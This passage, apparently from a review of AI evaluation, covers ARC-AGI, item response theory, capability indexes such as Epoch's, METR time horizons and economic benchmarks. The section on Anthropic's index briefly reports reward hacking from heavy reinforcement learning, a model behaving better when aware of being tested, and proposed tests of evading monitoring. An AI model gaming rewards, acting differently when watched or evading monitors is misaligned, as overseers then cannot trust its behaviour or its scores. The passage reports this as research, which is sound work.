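Very small systems have done surprisingly well too. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on the puzzles themselves, without the hidden answers. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, an approach in line with the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, and solves 13%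 of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. These systems learn efficiently from little data, but only within one kind of puzzle, and their makers built in useful ideas about grids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

Results on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 give some support to this warning. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have nearly the same score on ARC-AGI-2 (81.7% and 83.9%), but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 (2.55% and 72.44%). Differences in set-up may account for part of that gap, but if the ARC-AGI-2 grids had measured general learning efficiency, the two models should have scored much closer together on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

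The games are better evidence of learning, because the private ones were new to the models. Frieder's system was not trained on the test games. It learned during play only by writing confirmed rules and rejected guesses in its files, and it scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this result to many design choices, so the designer deserves some of the credit for the system's efficiency. A high score also doesn't rule out that a system practiced on many similar games beforehand.

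The best current models can learn unfamiliar, well-defined games from a few actions, which no model could do in early 2026. It is still unsettled whether they are intelligent by Chollet's definition, because nobody has measured how much relevant knowledge and experience the models or the human players brought to the games.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people learn to do. The next version of the benchmark, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Evaluators will find it harder to compute the difficulty of such tasks, or even to say in advance what a right answer looks like.

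## Can one number stand for a system's general ability?

Nobody can compute a system's universal intelligence, but ordinary test results are plentiful. People combine them into capability indexes to rank models and to judge how fast AI is improving. The simplest index averages the scores, but this can mislead because the scores may not share a scale. Some benchmarks report Elo ratings instead of percentages.

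An average also depends on which tests are in it. Suppose model A scores 90% on a coding test and 60% on a mathematics test, while model B scores 70% and 75%. A has the higher average, 75% to 72.5%. If a second mathematics test with the same results is added, B leads 73.3% to 70%, although neither model has changed.

Many models haven't taken the same tests. If model X scored 73% on an easy test and model Y scored 50% on a hard one, the scores alone can't show which model is better. An evaluator also needs to know how much harder the second test is.

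### Item response theory

Psychologists solve this problem with item response theory, which puts items and test-takers on one scale. In the version with three parameters per item, the chance that someone with ability θ (theta) gets an item right is

p(θ) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- b is the item's difficulty.
- a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.
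- c is the chance of getting the item right by guessing.

Hernández-Orallo gives the example of an item with a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1. A test-taker with ability 0 has about a 0.11 chance of answering correctly, barely better than the 0.1 chance from guessing. At ability 3, which equals the item's difficulty, the chance is 0.55, halfway between guessing and certainty. At ability 4, it is 0.84.

A computer searches for the abilities and item parameters that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. If a hard item discriminates well, a right answer to it counts for more in the ability estimate than it would in a plain average.

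### Choosing items to suit the model

The same curve shows which items are worth asking. If guessing is impossible (c = 0), the information that an item gives about ability is

information = a² · p(1 − p)

An item provides the most information about a test-taker's ability when the chance of success is one half. For an item with discrimination a = 1.5, the information is about 0.56 when the difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, but only 0.024 when the item is three units too hard.

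The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.3 takes about 20 well-matched items, or about 455 items that are three units too hard. An adaptive test therefore updates its estimate after each answer and chooses the next item near that estimate. It needs a few extra items at the start, when the estimate is still poor, but far fewer items overall than a fixed test that covers every level.

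This could save a lot of money on agent benchmarks, where one item may take hours of computing. But someone first has to estimate the difficulties from other models' answers, and these estimates may be wrong for a new kind of model. If spelling puzzles are unusually hard for the new model and calculus is unusually easy, its score will depend on which of the two the test selects.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

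Epoch AI applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark. The models can still be compared, because the scores of those tested on the same two benchmarks show how much harder one benchmark is than the other.

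In the earlier example, model X took the easy test and model Y took the hard one. A third model, Z, took both, scoring 50% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both tests, the formula makes the hard test one unit more difficult than the easy one. X scored 73% on the easy test, which places its capability one unit above that test's difficulty. Y scored 50% on the hard test, which places its capability level with that test's difficulty, at the same point on the scale as X. The two models are therefore equally capable, although their scores differ by 23 percentage points and they have no test in common.

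A single linking model would be a weak basis for such a comparison, since Z might simply be bad at the second test. Ho and colleagues therefore included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The public index has the same requirement and, according to Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change its predictions. Epoch AI had to choose the scale's zero and the size of its units, and did so by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

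In November 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in Epoch's newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had also just switched to a Bayesian statistical method, which produces a probability distribution for each model's capability instead of a single best estimate. Epoch can use these distributions to estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

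The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. But Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the method has trouble with perfect benchmark results. The curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score taken literally would imply unlimited capability. "Clipping" avoids this by replacing the perfect score with a slightly lower one. With α at 1, a score of 99% corresponds to a capability 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to 6.9 units. A model's results on other benchmarks limit the effect on its final score, but the choice of replacement matters more as models reach 100% on more benchmarks.

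### How far the index depends on the choice of tests

The index solves the problem of missing results, but whoever chooses the tests still influences the scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count about twice as much. They suggest using results for individual questions instead, but developers often don't publish them.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of benchmarks makes little difference to the overall order of models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares Epoch's index with a measure built from a different set of benchmarks and reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. A high correlation is easier to get when the sample mixes old, weak models with new, strong ones, so this result doesn't show that the two measures would rank the current leading models similarly.

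Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. A developer can raise a model's score by tuning the model to popular tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (ones anyone can download) do this more. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind closed ones. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of developers publishing only their best scores.

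Google DeepMind paid for the research behind the index, which ranks DeepMind's models, and two of the five researchers work there. Epoch says the index itself is its independent product, and it publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation.

### Are the units equal?

Epoch describes its scale as linear, which in theory makes a rise from 100 to 110 as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that are equal in the way degrees Celsius are. Without equal units, nobody can use a measure to show that AI is improving exponentially or that progress is levelling off.

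The formula itself supports this objection. Define new quantities C′ = e^C and D′ = e^D, and it becomes

expected score = 1/(1 + (D′/C′)^α)

This version predicts exactly the same benchmark scores as the original. But if a model line gains a constant number of units each year on the first scale, its capability on the second multiplies by a constant each year. The first graph is a straight line and the second is an exponential curve, and no benchmark result can show which is right. (Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strengths are related in the same way.)

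A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale. Converting from one scale to the other stretches the graph by the same factor just before and just after the change, so the ratio of the two speeds at that point stays the same. Epoch AI finds such a change around September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

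Ho and colleagues had already used an automatic method to look for a change in the pace of progress, and found that progress was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. When they tested the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected a speedup 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating its results as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

Even a real break in the top score can be hard to explain. In a comment on the LessWrong page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist separates the trend by company. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with the research, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was instead late to adopt the large-scale reasoning training that had already sped up OpenAI. This is a serious alternative to METR's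 estimate that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's speed-up. The index can't show which explanation is right because it measures only how capable the models became.

### Artificial Analysis's weighted average

Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach. It runs every model on a fixed set of tests with its own software, and its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the results. Because the models take the same tests under the same conditions, the company doesn't need a statistical model to fill in missing scores, and readers can trace a difference between two models' index scores to particular tests.

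Somebody has to set the weights, however, and users who care about different tasks may disagree with them. The company also has to replace tests as they saturate, so scores from different versions of the index, now in its fifth, are not directly comparable. Epoch can add a hard benchmark without discarding the old ones, which makes its scale better for comparing models released years apart, although its estimates for older models may shift slightly with each addition.

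### Anthropic's index and pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a different single number to decide when AI developers should slow down. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Pachocki's measure is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Loss is useful for this because developers can measure it before the later stages of training, and it doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark.

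Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes them in detail. First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. The table gives the loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

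| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

Developers can also easily make loss look worse. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer who wanted to stay under a limit could change the training method to raise the loss without harming the final product. To lower its score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse model or cheat on the tests, which auditors are more likely to notice. This is a good argument for using an index as a limit, but a company that uses an index to advertise has an incentive to inflate its score.

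Finally, a limit on loss alone might push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because intense training on a badly designed reward can make a model pursue high scores instead of what its developers wanted. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, misbehaviour scores fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was the model most aware of being tested, so its better behaviour may partly be a response to the tests. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

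The two measures also differ on recent progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. According to 机器之心, their analysis for METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

One weakness of Anthropic's index is that outsiders can't reproduce it. According to hugobowne's online notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal data to the public data, so the two indexes' scores aren't directly comparable. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and 174 on Epoch's, but the difference isn't evidence about the model.

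Comparisons between companies on Anthropic's index also need care. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2, but Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones. Comparisons among Claude models are more reliable. The strongest model Anthropic was using internally in November scored 186.3, and Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that its lead over Fable 5.2 is about as large as Opus 5.5's lead over Opus 5.

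Kaplan proposes using several measures rather than relying on one number. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Training compute, which several US laws use to decide which models need extra safeguards, is a poor substitute for these. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less, including some that were the most capable available.

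### Is there one general factor?

A single number makes the most sense if models that do well on one test also do well on the others. Researchers check this with factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reviews earlier studies, including those by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024), and Maimon and colleagues (2026), and adds a new one. The largest factor in Zhu's study is about as dominant as the one in Kearns's thesis on construct validity.

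| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | The first of three factors has 74.5% of the shared variation |

Part of the disagreement over the number of factors comes from the rules for counting them. One common rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than a single test does. A stricter rule keeps only factors larger than those random numbers would produce. Zhu found a single factor under both rules and extracted three only to explore the pattern further.

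The general factor may also partly reflect model size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, so size could account for about 36% of the differences between models' factor scores. When Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so even among models of similar size, those that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

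The general factor can be real even if it reflects differences in model size. If adding parameters improves a model at everything, then size is a cause of general ability. But a factor found across models of very different sizes may be much less useful for choosing between two of the same size.

### Zhu's tests of economic benchmarks

Developers keep the size of most leading models secret, so Zhu used release date instead. The data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 model configurations with results on all twelve tests. The same model could appear more than once with different reasoning settings.

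Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting the scores for date cut that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to +33 percentage points, so we can't conclude from this sample that the share fell. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because of better training.

Four of the twelve tests were economic benchmarks, which are meant to stand in for paid professional work or for tasks that take many steps and require tools. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure something the other tests don't, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before looking at the scores.

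In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Under the rule chosen in advance, they don't. They separated from the other benchmarks only when Zhu extracted three factors, which the rule didn't support.

The predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven, each rescaled to the same spread, explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but the interval for the reduction in squared error, 0.019 to 0.055, excludes zero. A single number therefore loses some information that is useful for prediction, even though the structural test found only one dimension worth keeping.

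These results are compatible. With 96 configurations, the structural test can distinguish a second factor from chance only if the factor is fairly large, but a much smaller one can improve predictions. The improvement appeared with linear models but reversed with decision-tree methods, although those methods made worse predictions overall.

These results don't show that the economic benchmarks measure a special ability to do paid work. The three factors improved predictions slightly more for the eight other tests, by 0.048 on average, than for the economic benchmarks, by 0.037. When Zhu left out one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Leaving out all four at once would better test whether they add anything new.

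The 77% figure also limits the case against plain averages, which work well when every model has a score on every test and the scores share a scale. An index, however it is computed, is a good way to see that a model from 2026 is far ahead of one from 2024. It is less useful to a buyer choosing between two models from the same month, because much of what it measures is the general progress both share.

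### What the single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues assume that one number can fully describe a model, an assumption they call false but useful. They check it by comparing the scores their formula predicts with the real ones. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. The errors differed between model families. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Another Epoch researcher, Greg Burnham, found a second component in nearly the same data and called it "Claudiness", meaning good coding with weak vision and mathematics.

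Epoch therefore also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In one of its examples, a model has a general score of 155 but a mathematics score of 160. Its mathematics results are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160, so its own general score understates its mathematical ability. A highly specialised model can have a low general score even if it is excellent in its own field.

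Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues went much further in 2025 with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It rates what each test item requires and what each model can handle on the same 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, knowledge of different fields, and other sources of difficulty, including how unusual the item is. Each scale starts at 0, for an item that makes no such demand, and rises to 5 or more.

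A language model rated about 16,000 items from 20 benchmarks, following written descriptions of each level of a demand. The researchers then measured how often a tested model succeeded at each level, and defined its ability on that scale as the level at which it would succeed half the time. This resembles item response theory, except that an item's difficulty comes from a description of the item rather than from how many models fail it. An evaluator can therefore rate a new item before any model has tried it.

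A program predicts whether a model will succeed on a new item by comparing the item's 18 ratings with patterns in the model's earlier successes and failures. The predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure needs a baseline for comparison, because always predicting success would also be right most of the time for a strong model.

Unlike an index, a profile like this can explain why a model fails. If a model can handle level 4 reasoning but only level 2 chemistry knowledge, a user can expect it to struggle with an advanced chemistry question, even if the question requires only simple reasoning. The ratings also show when a benchmark with "reasoning" in its name mostly requires specialist knowledge.

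The profile's accuracy depends on its scales and ratings. People chose the 18 demands, and a language model may rate an item's difficulty wrongly, especially if it can't solve the item itself. The method was also built for separate text questions. An agent that works for hours can fail because of one early mistake, and rating each step separately wouldn't show how often that happens.

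## What does the length of the tasks a system can finish tell us?

METR, the nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models, has a measure for agents that work on long tasks. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. A system's time horizon is the length, in human time, of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate. If a model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours.

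Most people find an hour of work easier to understand than a point on a capability index, and METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### Timing people, then testing models

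METR introduced the method in 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a working day.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that they earned extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR ignored the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits a scale based on ratios. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When no human attempt succeeds, a researcher estimates the length.

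Twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried the same tasks, with no time limit and a large token budget. METR now runs each model several times on every task and marks each attempt pass or fail.

### From passes and fails to hours

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The formula simplifies to

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

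where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The curve is nearly the same as in item response theory, with people's working times as the measure of difficulty.

Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.88, this is about 25 minutes. The table shows the rest of its curve.

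| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

GPT-5 was close to this example in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first estimates for the model as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%.

The gap is wide because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If β were 2, the 80% horizon would be an hour. But the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is therefore an average across tasks that vary widely in difficulty for the model. Someone who gives it the same kind of task every week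 may find that it nearly always succeeds or almost never does.

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models of the time could do some tasks that take experts hours, but were reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. This gap helps explain why models with excellent test scores could be little help at work.

### A measure of difficulty, not of running time

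METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, though people often read it that way. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. An agent can also run all night without getting as much done as a person could in ten minutes.

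A series of short tasks doesn't make a long one. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

### The doubling time and version 1.1

In March 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

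In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with an expanded set of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also removed or repaired tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these five.

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval, version 1.1 |
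|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The models were the same as before, but GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by more than an hour, mainly because of the new tasks and chance variation between runs. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the steeper trend isn't evidence that progress itself sped up.

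The new suite was nearly too easy within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the suite has plenty of tasks shorter and longer than that horizon. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks used in the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A measurement in that range is good evidence that a model can do long software tasks, but it can't reliably distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60.

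This jump overtook Cotra's forecast. In January she had predicted a top horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, while doubling every 131 days from Opus 4.5's five hours gave slightly more than 40. A forecaster who uses the chart therefore has to choose which years to fit, and that choice can double a forecast made just one year ahead.

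### How much the analysis matters

In early March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Later that month METR published an analysis of how much its other modelling choices mattered.

In one experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon is nine hours instead of 12. The logistic curve puts the chance of success on very short tasks near 100%, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, which keeps it higher at the long end. Removing those failures nearly doubles the 80% horizon, however, to more than two hours.

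METR then tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon could therefore be about eight hours instead of 12. A logistic curve with the same β for every model best predicted results on tasks not used to fit the curves. Under that curve, the 80% horizon remains the same small fraction of the 50% horizon as models improve.

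Other choices matter about as much:

- **Public tasks.** About 15% of the suite is public. Leaving those tasks out cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its excellent results on a few machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. A handful of tasks can still move a horizon by almost five hours.
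- **Human times.** METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about three times the task's true length in either direction, and 80% of researchers' guesses within four times. The tasks listed as longest probably include many overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to 60%.
- **The selection of tasks.** METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The published intervals already include it, and most of the alternative estimates fall inside them.

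### Is the trend firmer than the horizons?

Most of METR's alternatives reduce the 50% horizon, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports a correction that increases it. Ignoring people who failed makes a task look shorter than it is, since some of them would have needed much longer to finish. Accounting for their attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

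The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times were double their true values, every horizon would be doubled too, and correcting them would lower the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

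Results from a different set of machine learning problems agree with METR's more closely on the trend than on the horizons themselves. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's figure, but finds a similar doubling time of about five months.

A steady doubling time doesn't have to mean steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moving through the lower range would seem to speed up even if their ability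 rose at a constant rate. Hours have the same problem as the units of a capability index, but it is easier to overlook because hours are familiar.

### Software tasks, missing context and clean grading

Critics object that METR's tasks cover too little of what people do at work. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon on its suite doesn't mean a model can do every kind of two-hour intellectual task. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model's horizon can therefore be interpreted only if the kind of task is stated.

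The focus on software also makes the measure easier to tune for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, most of them in cybersecurity and machine learning. Developers train their models heavily on such work because customers want it, and one or two extra successes could raise the horizon considerably. The larger suite weakens this objection, but Opus 4.6's results on the public tasks show that it still applies.

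Human times may also be too long because the people METR hires don't know the project. An employee who has worked on the same code for years might need 30 minutes for something that takes a contractor two hours. METR accepts this too, and recommends reading "two hours" as the time a new employee or freelancer would need. That reading is reasonable for someone deciding whether to hire a freelancer, but the chart overstates how much of an experienced employee's day a model could take over.

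The objection about grading is harder to answer by rewording the claim, because it concerns whether a model can do the job at all, while the missing context mostly affects how to convert the hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a definite test of success, but much real work involves other people and results that no program can check. METR's studies found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

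Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that companies' own data now show how large the difference is. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam got the longer horizons by converting scores on Epoch's capability index rather than using METR's tests of those models. Some of the gap may come from that conversion, so the comparison is stronger evidence against extrapolating from the chart than against its measurements.

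### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the accompanying evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They concentrate on skills that matter for automating AI research, which METR had investigated at Anthropic earlier that month. They use an index called MCI alongside the time horizon.

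Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new tasks include some that are estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Timing people on tasks like these is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. METR had already relied on estimates for 26 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1. If estimates for longer tasks are as rough as METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours might take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

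The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports this result for models including GPT-6 Astra, citing The Information, and says that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal and Newsroom America both say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 figure was seven months. Four months is close to version 1.1's figure for the years since 2023. A working week is at the top of the range that Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year.

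The update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

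A likely reason for the difference is that developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program can automatically reward working code thousands of times. Good research questions are harder to reward this way because it may take months to find out whether a question was worth asking. Two tasks that each take a person a week can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model if a program can check the answer to only one of them.

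If every design in the evaluation-design task fails, a count of useful designs can't show which model came closest or whether this year's models are better than last year's. This problem is the opposite of saturation. To plot a trend for this kind of work, METR would need more detailed scoring or easier judgement tasks.

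## Do test scores predict how useful a system is in real work?

Workers usually start with less information than test-takers do. In one task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to send a prospective client a quote. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up international standards, and produces an Excel file. In a real office, the manager might first have to find out which price list is current, what the client actually needs, and whether a colleague has already promised a discount.

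In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined GDPval and two similar benchmarks. In all three, the model gets one fixed request and submits one set of results, whereas people at work ask questions, get feedback and revise. The tasks also leave out the policies and plans of the company the work is for.

A model's usefulness also depends on how long its work takes to check and how much its mistakes cost, even when its score stays the same. Suppose a model gets 95% of price quotes right, and a person needs an hour to write one. If someone can check a quote in ten minutes, the model saves most of that hour. If checking takes 50 minutes, it saves at most ten minutes. If nobody checks and a wrong quote costs the company $10,000 on average, errors cost an average of $500 per quote, which is far more than an hour's pay.

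Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts results outside the test, and researchers have to check it against real work. They have tried giving models real jobs and measuring how much people get done with a model's help.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

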